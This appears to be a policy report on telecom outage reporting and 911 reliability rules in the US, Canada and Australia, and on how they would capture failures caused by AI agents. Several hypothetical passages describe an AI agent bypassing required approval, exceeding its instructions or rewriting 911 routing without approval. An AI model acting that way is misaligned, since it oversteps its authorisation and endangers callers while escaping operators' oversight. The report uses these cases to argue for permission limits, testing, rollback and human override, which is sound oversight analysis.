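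The report would have explained much less about how the error arose if an AI agent had made it. FCC staff read AT&T's outage reports and written answers and interviewed its personnel. An engineer can explain which template they used or why they skipped a step, but investigators would have to reconstruct an agent's actions from records of its instructions, the network data it received, the commands it issued and the responses that came back. If AT&T had not kept those records, interviewing the agent's supervisor could not have replaced them.

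Approval would also be harder to describe. The FCC could separate the element's configuration from its loading because a different employee did each, but a single agent might do both in one run. Staff might have approved that particular change or only the general category it belonged to, as may be the case with Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian. "Lack of peer review" would be an accurate finding in either case, but an operator that had approved a whole category would need to narrow it, while one whose agent had bypassed a required approval would need to fix its access controls.

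If an agent made the mistake, the search for similar faults would also need different information. AT&T could look for equipment without the right controls because it knew what was missing. With an agent, the operator would also want to check every other change made by the same version under similar instructions, as would other companies that used the agent. The published AT&T report does not name the supplier or model of the misconfigured element, so another operator could learn the general lesson from it but could not tell whether it ran the same equipment.

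### Cause categories on the FCC's form

The NORS form has separate fields for a direct cause, a root cause and up to two contributing factors. The direct cause is the event that triggered the outage, and the root cause is the underlying problem that the company must correct to prevent another one. The company fills in each field from a standard list, which the FCC manual divides into 19 groups.

| Cause groups on the form | Could they record a faulty automated decision? |
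|---|---|
| Cable Damage; Cable Damage/Malfunction; Hardware Failure; Design – Hardware; Power Failure; Environment – External; Environment (Internal); Diversity Failure; Simplex Condition; Spare | No. They cover physical damage, broken equipment and missing backups |
| Design – Firmware | Only if equipment failed to recover properly or did not show its true state |
| Design – Software | In part. It includes bad code, wrong configuration data and systems that accept dangerous commands without a warning |
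| Procedural – Service Provider; Procedural – System Vendor; Procedural – Other Vendor/Contractor | In part. They include weak supervision, employee error and poor documentation |
| Planned Maintenance | In part. It includes scheduled work that failed or had a greater effect than expected |
| Traffic/System Overload | In part. It includes an inappropriate response by a system to congestion |
| Insufficient Data; Other/Unknown | Yes, but they would reveal nothing about the decision |

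None of the groups specifically identifies an automated decision. Traffic/System Overload comes closest, because one of its entries covers a network management system that responded badly, but it applies only to congestion. Design – Software suits a programming error better than a bad choice by an AI model, because an agent can select a harmful setting while its code runs exactly as its developers intended. Model drift fits that group even less well, since the software may not have changed.

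If a vendor or contractor does unauthorised work, the operator can select "Ad hoc Activities, Outside Scope of MOP" (an MOP, or method of procedure, is the written plan for a job). The procedural group for the operator's own work has no such entry. The code for an agent that exceeded its instructions might therefore depend on whether the operator treated it as a vendor's product or as part of its own staff's work. In the second case, the nearest entry is "Insufficient Supervision/Control or Employee Error", which is probably also the best description of the AT&T outage. An FCC analyst who sorted reports by code could not tell an outage caused by such an agent from one like AT&T's.

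Even so, the form is better than one with a single cause field. After a failure like the one involving Kiro, a telecom operator could record the agent's action as the direct cause and the excessive permissions as the root cause. But the operator would still have to describe the agent's action with a code written for people or ordinary software.

The form also has text fields, where operators must describe the sequence of events in enough detail for a reader to reach the same conclusions about the direct and root causes. A complete answer would surely mention an AI agent that made the triggering change. It might omit an AI tool that wrote a script months earlier or gave an engineer bad advice, because an operator could explain the fault without mentioning the tool. Analysts would also have to search for many terms, such as "agent", "automation", "orchestrator" or a product name.

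In another field, operators enter the vendor, equipment and, if applicable, software release involved in the failure. This could help the FCC connect outages at operators that use the same product. In the AT&T case, however, the company would naturally have entered the misconfigured element. If an agent had configured it, AT&T could have completed the field accurately without naming the agent or its supplier.

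Resellers' reports would help to show how many people an outage affected but would add little else. A reseller can tick a box for a failure in another company's network and select "Outside Owned Network" as the cause, but it would rarely know what software the host network used.

Adding a code for automated decisions may not require a long rulemaking. The FCC has authorized its Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau, which runs NORS, to revise the filing system and its template. But when the FCC changed its disaster forms in 2026, it said that public notice and comment were appropriate for changes to the information companies must file. A new option in an existing menu might fall within the bureau's authority, while a set of mandatory questions about AI probably would not. Some in the industry would object to either. In a proceeding on 911 service, the telecom standards body ATIS called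 an expansion of Part 4 unnecessary and urged the FCC to reduce existing burdens instead (*Reply Comments of the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions*, 2025).

### Verizon's "software issue"

Verizon's outage on 14 January 2026 lasted at least ten hours and affected millions of customers, many of whom could not call or text. Downdetector, a website that collects user complaints, received more than 2.3 million reports. Two days later, the House Committee on Homeland Security requested a briefing in its *Letter to Verizon* (2026) and complained that the company had not sufficiently explained the cause to the public.

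Verizon attributed the outage to "a software issue" in a 20 January statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Says Major Outage Caused by ‘Software Issue’* (2026). The company said it was conducting a full review and had no indication of a cybersecurity problem. It offered affected customers a $20 credit.

"Software issue" could mean a supplier's bug, an engineer's mistake in a configuration file, a faulty script or a decision by an AI agent. No public evidence shows that AI or automation caused this outage, though outsiders have reason to ask about automation because Verizon relies heavily on automatic configuration changes.

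The FCC should have known much more than the public by then. An outage of this size easily meets the Part 4 tests. If Verizon discovered the outage on the day it began, its initial report was due on 17 January, three days before its public statement, and its final report on 13 February. The final report should contain a direct cause, a root cause and a narrative.

On 28 January, the FCC opened a public docket, where anyone can submit comments. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information on Effects* (2026) contains dozens of questions for the public, including whether customers could reach 911, how hospitals and public safety agencies coped, and whether Verizon communicated well. None of the questions is about which software failed, who or what changed it, or how Verizon had tested it. This omission is understandable because customers would not know the answers,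 but it made the docket unlikely to reveal the technical cause.

The comment period closed on 16 March. As of early December 2026, almost eleven months after the outage, the FCC does not appear to have published any findings, whereas its report on the AT&T outage took five months.

### Who can read the reports

The FCC presumes that outage reports are confidential, to protect sensitive and proprietary information about networks. Its staff use them to identify trends and investigate major failures. Users at the Department of Homeland Security also have access to all outage reports, according to the FCC's *Network Outage Reporting System User Manual* (2021).

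Other federal agencies, states, Tribal nations and US territories can apply for read-only access to the reports relevant to their areas. They must show that they are officially responsible for emergency management or first responder support, and certify that they will keep the information confidential. Each agency can normally have up to five accounts. An agency may share information with local emergency agencies that need it for public safety, but not for other purposes. A state official could use a report to send help to a town without 911 service, but not to write a public study of AI failures.

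Other operators, customers and independent researchers have no access to the reports. The 911 call centres are a limited exception, because an operator must tell them the best-known cause of an outage that could affect them. This helps a centre respond during the emergency, but a message sent half an hour after the operator discovers the outage will often contain only a guess at the cause.

Security is the most persuasive reason for confidentiality. A final report can identify the failed equipment and its software release, show that there was no backup route and explain how one fault disabled a large area. An attacker who could read thousands of these reports would learn which weaknesses to look for. Details of an AI agent's permissions and instructions could be just as useful to someone who wanted to manipulate it.

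Confidentiality may also lead an operator to write more openly about a failed test, because competitors and customers' lawyers cannot read the report. The FCC credits NORS with helping to develop best practices through what it calls a "data-driven, self-improvement model". That model depends on reports with more detail than a press statement.

However, this model is slow if other operators have to wait for the FCC to recognise a pattern and publish advice. Suppose a supplier's agent misreads one type of router and causes an outage at the first operator to install it. A second operator could avoid the same outage if it learned of the fault within days. Part 4 doesn't require the first operator or the supplier to warn it, although the supplier might warn its other customers anyway, and the FCC could take months to publish anything.

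Publication also lets outsiders test a company's explanation. On the day of its outage, AT&T said it had used an "incorrect process" while expanding its network. The FCC's investigation confirmed this but also found inadequate tests, missing controls and too little capacity for phones to reconnect.

The AT&T report suggests a reasonable compromise, since it describes the sequence of failures in detail without identifying the element's supplier or location. Confidentiality does not prevent the FCC from publishing similar accounts of smaller outages, or from releasing annual totals by cause without naming companies. But the totals could not show how many outages involved automated decisions until the form had a way to record such decisions.

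### Outage reports during disasters

In a major disaster, the FCC can activate a different system, the Disaster Information Reporting System (DIRS), in the affected area. Companies there must report the condition of their infrastructure every day. The FCC suspends ordinary NORS reports for companies that own or operate their facilities and file in DIRS on time. This arrangement predates 2026, but the order the FCC adopted on 20 May 2026 changed what companies must report in DIRS.

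The order replaces ten worksheets with one form and lets people who file by hand report "no change" with one click. It exempts resellers from DIRS, but not from NORS. It makes reporting information about broadband users voluntary for everyone except recipients of certain federal funds in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. Operators of public safety networks, such as FirstNet, must start reporting the condition of those networks, but not before 30 November 2026.

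The FCC also abolished the DIRS final report, which companies had to file within 24 hours after the system closed. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute, argued that the report provided accountability and a record for analysing outages. The FCC replied that companies often could not predict when they would restore service, and that wrong estimates led emergency managers to misdirect resources. It estimated that ending the report would save the whole industry about $36,000 a year. The report was a single text field that companies often completed while repairs were still under way, so removing it probably loses little information about causes.

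The suspension of NORS matters more. DIRS is designed to tell emergency managers which equipment is down, where it is and whether it has power, while NORS collects root causes and the effects on subscribers. Industry groups asked the FCC to suspend NORS during DIRS-Lite, a voluntary version of DIRS for less severe disasters. The FCC refused, partly because it agreed with the advocacy group Public Knowledge that this could leave a gap in its information when outages are most likely. The same reasoning applies to full DIRS activations, during which NORS is still suspended.

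Disasters are also a demanding test of autonomous networks. After a hurricane, an AI radio controller might have to work with half its base stations missing, unusual traffic and unreliable measurements, conditions that could differ greatly from its training data. If it tried to extend coverage from the surviving stations and knocked 50 of them out of service by overloading them, the operator's daily report would include those 50 among the stations that were down. Emergency managers would get the information they need, but no root-cause report would show which stations the storm disabled and which the controller did. A faulty software update unrelated to the storm could likewise escape an ordinary report.

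The suspension affects only a small part of the country at any time. The FCC estimates that it activates DIRS in an average of 339 counties a year, about one in nine, and that an activation lasts 14 days on average. That is roughly 0.4% of all county-days. The loss to the overall outage statistics is therefore modest, but those days are some of the most useful of the year for learning how AI systems behave under extreme conditions.

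## Reliability certification for US emergency calls

Companies that route or deliver 911 calls in the United States must take "reasonable measures" to provide reliable 911 service, whether or not anything has failed. A corporate officer must certify those measures to the FCC under penalty of perjury. Until August 2026, companies filed this certification every year. It covers circuits, power and alarms, and its rules do not mention AI.

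### What providers certify

In June 2012, a derecho, a fast-moving line of violent thunderstorms, left millions of people in the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic without 911, some for several days. Four call centres in northern Virginia lost service completely. The FCC's *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026) reports that agency staff found providers could largely have avoided or limited these failures if more of them had followed the industry's existing best practices. In response, the FCC introduced a certification duty in 2013 based on some of those practices.

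For older, circuit-based 911 networks, it has three parts:

- **Separate circuits.** Calls must have two physical routes with no shared cable or equipment whose failure would cut both. Providers label these circuits in their records, so that nobody later moves both onto one route, and audit them every year.
- **Backup power.** An office that directly serves a 911 call centre needs 24 hours of backup power. An office with a selective router, the switch that chooses a call centre for each call, needs 72 hours.
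- **Network monitoring.** Alarm data must travel over physically separate links, so that a single break cannot hide an outage from the operations centre.

A provider that does not meet one of these benchmarks can instead certify an alternative measure that is "reasonably sufficient to mitigate the risk of failure". In 2013, the FCC said that spreading equipment around a single building might be enough in some cases. In its 2026 example, a state decides that a second line to a remote call centre costs too much, so the provider uses software that automatically sends calls to another centre when the first goes offline. The FCC expects to accept this. A provider can therefore certify automation in place of a second line, but it does not have to certify who or what may change the software.

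### The 2026 rules for internet-based 911

Internet-based 911, known as Next Generation 911, collects calls from large regions at relatively few facilities. Some of these facilities belong to companies that the 2013 rules did not clearly cover. One such company, Sinch, says its 911 service reaches more than 30% of the US population. The FCC adopted new rules on 25 June 2026 after several statewide outages, some of which began with a single cut fibre.

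The rules now cover large transport networks, companies that combine 911 traffic from several operators, and shared systems that locate callers or convert calls between formats. They still exempt operators that only originate calls and rely on another company to deliver them. An AI controller in a mobile operator's radio network is therefore outside the certification. The part of AT&T's network that failed in February 2024 was probably outside it too.

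The benchmarks for internet-based networks rely heavily on automation. A provider can meet them with automatic rerouting over geographically separate equipment, load balancing, continuous power with automatic switching to a distant backup site, and automatic fault detection. The National Law Review's *Is the FCC Close to Finalizing its New NG911 Reliability Rules?* (2026) summarises the FCC's 2025 proposal, which was stricter in several respects.

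| Subject | Proposed in 2025 | Adopted in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single points of failure on internet-based routes | Eliminate all of them | Reasonably mitigate the risk |
| Smallest transport facility covered | 155 megabits per second | 2.5 gigabits per second |
| Exchange of calls between states | Annual tests with at least two other states' networks, or an equivalent | One report on actions and plans |
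| Certification | Annual | Once, with updates after material changes |

The annual filing ended on 10 August 2026, according to the FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2026). The new certification is due 18 months after a public notice, which the FCC had not issued when it published the guide on 3 August. Even if the notice had appeared on 10 August, no provider would have to certify before February 2028. Companies covered since 2013 must still take reasonable measures.

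After its first filing, a provider must update the certification within 90 days of discovering a material change that makes it inaccurate. The FCC argued that annual filings created needless work when nothing had changed and were a poor source of timely information. If the certification covered AI agents, this system could suit them better than an annual one, because a provider might have to report a new agent within months of introducing it.

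### How an unsupervised agent could pass

In an internet-based 911 network, software looks up the caller's location and finds the call centre for that area. It then applies a routing policy, a set of rules that can redirect calls based on the time of day, the call's priority or how busy each centre is. If a provider let an AI agent edit this policy without approval, the agent could send one county's calls to a distant centre that cannot dispatch the county's ambulances.

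The provider could meet every benchmark while sending calls to the wrong centre. Its physical routes would be separate, but they would all lead to that centre. Its backup site would have power, but switching to it would repeat the error if it used the same routing policy. The monitoring system might not raise an alarm, because these systems commonly check that devices answer regular "heartbeat" signals, and every device would be working. Calls would connect, so the first warning might come from a dispatcher who didn't recognise the street names.

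The reliability rule treats a provider that meets the benchmarks as having taken reasonable measures, so the FCC would have little basis for ordering a remedy under it. The provider also would not have to update its certification when it gave the agent control. A material change to "operations" requires an update only if it makes the earlier certification inaccurate, and a statement about cables, power and alarms would still be true.

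A provider would not have to update its certification if it corrected an error within 90 days of discovering it, even if the error had made the certification inaccurate. An agent that acted every 15 minutes could complete 8,640 cycles in that time.

The FCC could have addressed software more directly. NENA, an association of 911 professionals, told the agency that software defects were the most common cause of failure in internet-based 911. It also warned that running identical software throughout a network can create a single point of failure, even if the network has many separate cables. NENA asked for a software benchmark but later withdrew the request in favour of a broader inquiry. The FCC agreed that software failures had caused multistate outages, but it left the issue to a future proceeding and asked CSRIC, its advisory council on network reliability, to study it. NENA described software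 defects in general and did not attribute any to AI.

Two existing provisions could still apply indirectly to an AI agent. The officer who signs the certification must attest that the company has adequate internal controls to bring material information about network operations and maintenance to the officer's attention. An officer who did not know that an agent could rewrite 911 routing would have trouble defending that statement. The FCC's Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau can also require providers to answer additional questions about their 911 services, such as which automated systems can change call routing without approval. A new mandatory question might first need clearance from the White House budget office.

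### A certification of automated changes

An officer could certify the limits and checks on an agent, but could not realistically certify every change it makes. For 911 routing, the certification might have five parts.

| Part | What the officer would certify | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Access controls limit the agent to a written list. It may move overflow calls between named centres, for example, but may not remove a centre's last route | Permission settings and a log of blocked commands |
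| Testing | Simulated calls from every affected area reach the right centre before and after each change | Results for each version of the software and AI model |
| Staged introduction | A change goes to one site first, while the backup site keeps the old policy for a set period | The time and result of each stage |
| Rollback | Staff can restore the previous policy within a stated time, without using the agent | Results of regular drills |
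| Human override | Staff can stop the agent at any hour, and calls continue to flow without it | Results of drills and a record of each real use |

The simulated calls would detect the misrouting of the county's calls, which the heartbeat signals would miss. Introducing a new policy in stages would also make the existing backup requirement more useful, because the second site would still have a working policy.

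A new version of the AI model would have to count as a material change, since it could behave differently even if the provider had not changed any settings. This could be difficult when a supplier controls the model. Under the current rules, a provider remains responsible for facilities it leases, but if a supplier withholds information, the provider can describe its unsuccessful efforts to get it, and the FCC takes those circumstances into account. That may be reasonable for a leased cable, whose route rarely changes, but for an AI agent the provider would need a contract that required notice before every model update.

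State, territorial and tribal 911 authorities could use the answers. Under the 2026 rules, they will be able to request certifications for their areas, and providers must supply them within 14 days. A state could then ask why an agent had permission to redirect its calls. The technical details would remain confidential, as they do in outage reports.

### The FCC's voluntary practices

The FCC already recommends several of these safeguards. After the AT&T outage, its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024) restated CSRIC's advice on change management. Operators should have a documented plan for reversing maintenance work and consider trying new procedures and commands in a laboratory that simulates the target network and its load. They should also verify complex configuration changes before making them and test the network afterwards.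 The FCC added that missing peer reviews and management approvals had contributed to recent outages.

The practices listed in the notice are voluntary, and some apply only "where appropriate". They also suit engineers better than AI agents. One is to test a command before its first use in the field, which makes sense if staff will reuse the command many times. An agent may write a new command each time, so one successful test is weaker evidence that the next change will work. The practices do not include limits on a program's permissions, staged rollout or a way to stop an automated system.

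### Mandatory standards for the electricity grid

The US electricity grid has binding reliability standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops them with the industry, and they become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) records FERC's approval of standards on the data and models that grid planners and operators need. NERC had filed them less than four months earlier.

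One NERC standard, CIP-010, directly addresses change management by requiring utilities to keep a baseline record of the software on important control systems, and to authorise and document changes from that baseline. This is a stronger constraint than the FCC's advice, but it may still miss changes to AI tools. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a consultancy's blog post, points out that a supplier's model update can change how an AI tool behaves without altering the baseline. The change might then never go through the utility's approval process.

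According to a commentary published by Energy Central, almost all of NERC's security standards predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it, but utilities are still not free to use AI wherever they like.

NERC's most prominent AI-related work in 2026 concerns data centres as users of electricity. In July, FERC directed NERC to write mandatory standards for them (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The draft passed its final industry ballot in October and would apply to computing sites that draw at least 50 megawatts from high-voltage lines (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The standards would protect the grid from sudden changes in demand, but would not govern an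 AI system that helped to run it.

Most of the work on AI in grid control rooms is guidance. *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants* (Wills) describes federal cybersecurity advice on using AI with industrial equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning that gives staff real-time recommendations but leaves the decisions to them. Grid regulation therefore offers telecom regulators a model for mandatory change control, but not yet for governing autonomous AI.

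### Should the change standards be mandatory?

The FCC's history is the best argument for making best practices mandatory. Best practices existed before both the 2012 storm and the 2024 AT&T outage, and each time the agency concluded that following them would probably have prevented or reduced the failure. It created a duty after the storm but only issued a reminder after the outage. Callers also cannot choose the company that routes their 911 calls, so they cannot reward a careful one.

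Opponents can point to the same history as evidence that detailed rules freeze engineering practice. The 2013 benchmarks assumed fixed circuits, so internet-based providers had to describe their normal methods as "alternative measures" and justify them in writing. The FCC took 13 years to update the benchmarks, and AI tools change far faster than that.

A rule can specify a function and let companies choose the method. When the network company Lumen called the new monitoring benchmark overly prescriptive, the FCC answered that the benchmark required automatic detection and alarms but no particular product or design. A rule that staff must be able to restore the previous routing within ten minutes would also leave the method open, and would be easier to check than a duty to "reasonably mitigate" a risk. The United Kingdom relies more on duties stated as outcomes, which leave companies even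 more freedom.

The objection about paperwork is stronger. NENA told the FCC that backup power systems too often failed when providers needed them, even though the certification had covered backup power since 2013. Similarly, Brian Rosen, who commented on the proposal, said that virtually all contracts for internet-based 911 services promise 99.999% availability, or about five minutes of downtime a year, but that he had seen many failures lasting hours. A group of Colorado 911 authorities asked for periodic tests and outside audits of the certifications, but the FCC declined to require them because they could greatly increase costs.

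Good evidence should be cheaper to collect for automated changes, though. An agent's software can log every command, and a rollback drill shows whether the old routing can be restored in time. Providers must already keep test records for two years to support their certifications. The FCC could require drill results in the certification and limit outside audits to the few companies whose errors could disrupt 911 in several states. With those limits, a mandatory standard for automated changes to 911 routing seems worth its cost.

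## The Rogers outage in Canada and automated risk ratings

A duty to test and approve risky changes works only if the operator correctly identifies which changes are risky. At Rogers Communications, one of Canada's largest telecom operators, an algorithm helped identify them. In July 2022, it rated a change to the core network as low risk. The change disconnected more than 12 million customers for about a day.

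The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), the national regulator, commissioned an independent review from the consultancy Xona Partners. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) attributes the outage to a configuration error by Rogers staff and does not suggest that the risk-rating algorithm used AI. The outage is still the closest documented case in telecoms of automation approving a harmful change, because the rating determined how closely people had to examine the change.

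### How a deleted filter stopped the network

Rogers' mobile and fixed networks shared one core. The company was several weeks into a seven-phase upgrade of that core, and the outage began during the sixth phase.

Routes tell routers where to send traffic. Rogers' distribution routers, which connect the customer networks to the core, held a full set of internet routes, far more than the core routers could handle. A filter controlled which routes reached the core. At 4:43 AM Eastern time on 8 July, staff deleted the filter from the first distribution router while tidying up its configuration.

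The core routers began to fail within two minutes. By 4:58 AM, the flood of routes had exceeded their memory limits and they could no longer process traffic. A cap on the number of routes each core router would accept could have prevented the outage, but Rogers had not set one.

The failure also cut off the people who had to repair it. Engineers normally reach the routers through a separate management network, but Rogers' management network depended on the core that had failed. The network operations centre had no backup link from another company, so technicians had to travel to the equipment. Many also relied on phones that used the Rogers network, and nearly five hours passed before the company sent other operators' SIM cards to remote sites.

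Without the routers' error logs, staff took about 14 hours to find the cause. They had made several changes that night, so it was hard to decide which one to reverse. They also concentrated at first on the core routers instead of the distribution routers.

An AI repair agent that used the same management network would have lost access too. A safeguard on the router might still have worked. Some routers can automatically restore their previous configuration if an engineer loses contact before confirming a change. Rogers had not switched this feature on, though Xona Partners could not tell whether it would have helped on the distribution routers.

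Rogers had learned from an outage in April 2021 to reconnect phones gradually. Doing so when it restored service in 2022 avoided the kind of registration overload that later delayed AT&T's recovery.

### How the rating fell from high to low

According to the review's summary, Rogers initially rated the seven-phase upgrade "High" risk, and the algorithm downgraded the sixth phase to "Low" because the earlier phases had succeeded. The detailed findings show a more gradual decline, with the first change rated "High", later ones "Medium", and the change that caused the outage "Low". According to these findings, the algorithm "weighs prior success into the risk assessment value".

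Because the change was rated low risk, it did not need extra scrutiny, approval from more senior staff or a laboratory test. Rogers' audit of the change also missed the error. Xona Partners concluded that, under industry norms, the change should have been rated high risk and tested in a laboratory because it affected how routes reached the core.

People approved the work, and Rogers (2022) confirmed in answers to the CRTC that the approved procedure included deleting the filter. The algorithm contributed by reducing the number of checks on that procedure. AT&T's later remedy, which blocks maintenance until someone confirms any required peer review, would probably not have stopped the Rogers change, because the low rating had removed the requirement for further checks.

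The earlier phases were weak evidence about the sixth because they involved different changes. If the filter was still in place during those phases, their success could not show what would happen without it. Even five successes with very similar changes would have proved little. If each change had a 10% chance of causing an outage, all five would succeed 59% of the time.

A run of successes also doesn't show how much damage a failure would do. It might justify a lower estimate of the chance of an error, but an error in this part of the network could still disable the whole core. The reviewers criticised the rating for ignoring that danger.

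The algorithm may also have removed the checks that made the earlier phases succeed. The first phase had a high rating, so it presumably went through laboratory tests and senior approval. If those checks helped the first phase succeed, its success was a reason to keep them for later phases.

An operator that makes thousands of nearly identical changes cannot send each one to a senior engineer, and a long record of success with the same command on the same equipment is a good reason for lighter checks. But it is hard to decide which changes are similar enough to count toward that record. The NGMN Alliance's advice to extend AI agents' authority as they prove reliable raises the same problem, because an agent that has safely retuned 10,000 base stations has not shown that it can safely edit a routing filter in the core.

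Replacing the algorithm with an AI model would not necessarily solve this problem. Most past changes succeeded and disasters are rare, so a model trained on an operator's records could learn to lower the risk rating after a series of successful changes, even if no one had written that rule. An investigator would need the operator's records to find out why the model had lowered a rating, just as they would to explain an agent's commands.

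Rogers has since introduced a new risk-rating algorithm. Xona Partners found that it would have rated the 2022 change as high risk and required stricter audits and approvals, but cautioned that only real use would show how well it works. A laboratory test can now lower a change's rating. This is sensible if the laboratory closely matches the live network, but if it doesn't, a successful test could be as misleading as a successful earlier phase. Xona also advised Rogers to keep auditing its automation tools because errors or poor data in them could cause future outages.

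### Canada's reporting rules

Rogers notified the CRTC more than six and a half hours after deleting the filter. Canadian carriers then had no general duty to report outages to the regulator, which often learned of them from the news or from complaints. In a February 2023 notice, the CRTC (2023) required all Canadian carriers to report outages on an interim basis from 8 March 2023. The CRTC (2025) adopted final rules on 4 September 2025, but they have not taken effect.

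| | Interim rules, in force | Final rules, suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | An outage of over an hour for more than 100,000 subscribers, or for a significant share of the carrier's customers | Complete loss of a service for at least 30 minutes, with at least 600,000 user-minutes |
| Other triggers | Outages that affect areas with no other carrier, critical infrastructure, major transport facilities or a 911 network | Isolation of a remote, isolated or rural community for at least 30 minutes. Separate rules cover 911, public alerts and some specialised services |
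| Notice to the CRTC | Within two hours of becoming aware | Within two hours of becoming aware |
| Full report | Within 14 days of notifying the CRTC | Within 30 days of restoring service |
| Main contents | Causes, repairs, effects on emergency and accessibility services, and plans to prevent a similar outage | Also the number of users, areas and other providers affected, and the lessons learned |

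The final rules also cover failures in the systems of an operator's contractors, so an operator would have to report a large enough outage that began with a contractor's AI agent. But unlike a US reseller, it would not have to report an outage caused by another telecom provider's network.

The final rules were due to start on 4 November 2025. Seven companies, including Rogers, Bell and Telus, asked the CRTC to reconsider them. Cartt's *CRTC delays implementation date for new outage reporting requirements* reports that the CRTC suspended the start date and kept the interim rules in place. As of early December 2026, the CRTC does not appear to have ruled on the request.

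The companies object mainly to the number of reports. In a March letter, *Telecom* (2026), CRTC staff asked them to support their estimate that the new threshold would produce more than 1,000 reports. The companies want a threshold of 50,000 users for one hour or, failing that, 1.8 million user-minutes. They also argue that publishing basic facts about each outage would threaten national security, partly because AI makes it easier to combine and analyse large amounts of data.

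A higher threshold would save work but exclude many medium-sized failures. For example, an outage that disconnected 20,000 users for 45 minutes would total 900,000 user-minutes. It would be reportable under the final rules but not under either of the companies' proposals. Outages of this size may reveal a fault in an AI agent before a national outage does.

### The three test events in Canada

| Event | Interim rules | Final rules |
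|---|---|---|
| Long outage | Reportable | Reportable, at 600 times the user-minute threshold |
| Short outage | Not under the main threshold, but possibly under another trigger | Not reportable, because it lasts only 12 minutes |
| Slow degradation | Almost certainly not reportable for a large carrier | Not reportable, because users never lose service completely |

The long outage would be reportable in Canada even if the 2 million affected users lost only their home internet, which the US user-minute test does not count.

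The interim rules are less clear about the short outage. As worded, their one-hour minimum applies to the subscriber trigger but not to the others. A 12-minute failure could therefore be reportable if it affected critical infrastructure or an area with no other carrier, which is quite possible with 400,000 users. The final rules would set a 30-minute minimum, which would exclude the short outage altogether.

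Some participants asked the CRTC to count degraded service in the final rules. The CRTC refused because degradation is hard to define or measure and depends partly on each user's experience. That reason is weaker when an AI controller already measures connection quality every 15 minutes. Commissioner Bram Abramson dissented and proposed covering any service that was "functionally unusable". But his test would also exclude the slow degradation, because a connection of 60 megabits per second is still usable.

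Neither set of reporting rules would have constrained the AI in any of the three events, because neither requires a test, a staged rollout or human approval before a change. When the CRTC adopted the final reporting rules, it was still consulting on how operators should design and run their networks to make them more resilient.

### Routine reports and the independent review

The algorithm's role became public through a special investigation. There was no routine report in 2022, so the CRTC sent Rogers detailed questions. On 5 August, it asked how the company had classified the change and whether it was high-risk. Rogers requested confidentiality for part of its answer. The regulator may have known about the rating within weeks, but the independent review appears to have given the first full public explanation in 2024.

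The reviewers had much more information than a standard report provides. They asked Rogers several rounds of questions and met its technical staff and managers. But they relied mostly on what the company told them, and Rogers did not confirm how many changes it had made that night. Rogers had written a comprehensive root-cause report after the April 2021 outage but did not provide one for the 2022 outage.

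If the interim rules had applied, Rogers could have truthfully reported that staff deleted a routing filter and that the core routers lacked overload protection. It might also have included the algorithm in its plans to prevent another outage, since it later replaced it. But the company would first have had to connect the outage to the rating within 14 days. The risk rating was only one of the 16 deficiencies that Xona Partners eventually listed.

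After some Bell customers lost data service abroad in October 2025, the company told the CRTC that the cause was "a capacity issue in our charging system", according to iPhone in Canada's *Bell Explains Cause of October Roaming Outage in CRTC Report* (2025). That explanation identifies the system that failed but not who or what had set its capacity. Bell's public explanation of an outage earlier that year was even vaguer. CJME reports that the company blamed a "technical issue" for the outage, which lasted nearly two hours in Ontario and Quebec after an update affected some of its routers. Nothing suggests that an algorithm misjudged the risk in either case, but neither explanation would reveal it if one had.

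The independent review was slow to reach other operators. The CRTC's *Telecom*, a staff letter to Rogers, included a confidential version dated 12 December 2023, 17 months after the outage. The regulator published a summary in July 2024 and agreed to release the full review after public interest groups asked for it, according to Cartt's *CRTC to publish full Xona report on Rogers's July 2022 outage*. The full version is dated November 2024, 28 months after the outage.

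The public version still has many redactions. The CRTC's *General Information* page on the case lists a request from Vaxination Informatique, a consultancy, for the passages that Rogers had removed. Both steps of the new risk algorithm are omitted, so other operators cannot compare it with their own. Rogers shared some information about the causes of the outage with those operators through a committee of government and industry representatives.

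Regulators can use routine reports to count outages and follow trends, but should not rely on them to explain why an operator's approval process let a bad change through. Asking whether software had set or lowered the change's risk rating would help, and an operator could usually answer from the change ticket. If the answer revealed a serious weakness, the regulator could commission an independent review, even if the outage was small, and warn other operators before the review was complete. A warning that ratings should not fall just because earlier, different changes succeeded would not have disclosed anything sensitive about Rogers' routers.

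## The Optus emergency-call failure in Australia

On 18 September 2025, Nokia, a contractor for the Australian operator Optus, began a firewall upgrade that its staff had rated "no impact". For the next 14 hours, most emergency calls that depended on that part of the network failed, while ordinary calls continued. Optus eventually found that 455 people had been unable to reach Triple Zero (000), the national emergency number, according to Information Age's *Behind the scenes of the Optus Triple Zero outage*.

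Early reports linked the failure to four deaths, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. By December, Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* put the number at two. Optus blamed human error, and nothing suggests that AI was involved.

### Why only emergency calls failed

Optus's board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, a former telecom director. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, published a detailed summary of the review. Staff did not normally need to isolate this type of firewall from traffic to upgrade it, but an Optus engineer chose to do so "to err on the side of caution". Isolating it meant locking the gateway its calls passed through, so staff first had to divert the traffic. Nokia selected a procedure from 2022 that left out the diversion, and three peer reviews missed the omission.

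Nokia had rated the change "no impact", so the change did not get a deeper engineering review or scrutiny by senior staff. As at Rogers, earlier successes would have been poor evidence of safety, because none of the six previous upgrades of this type had involved locking a gateway.

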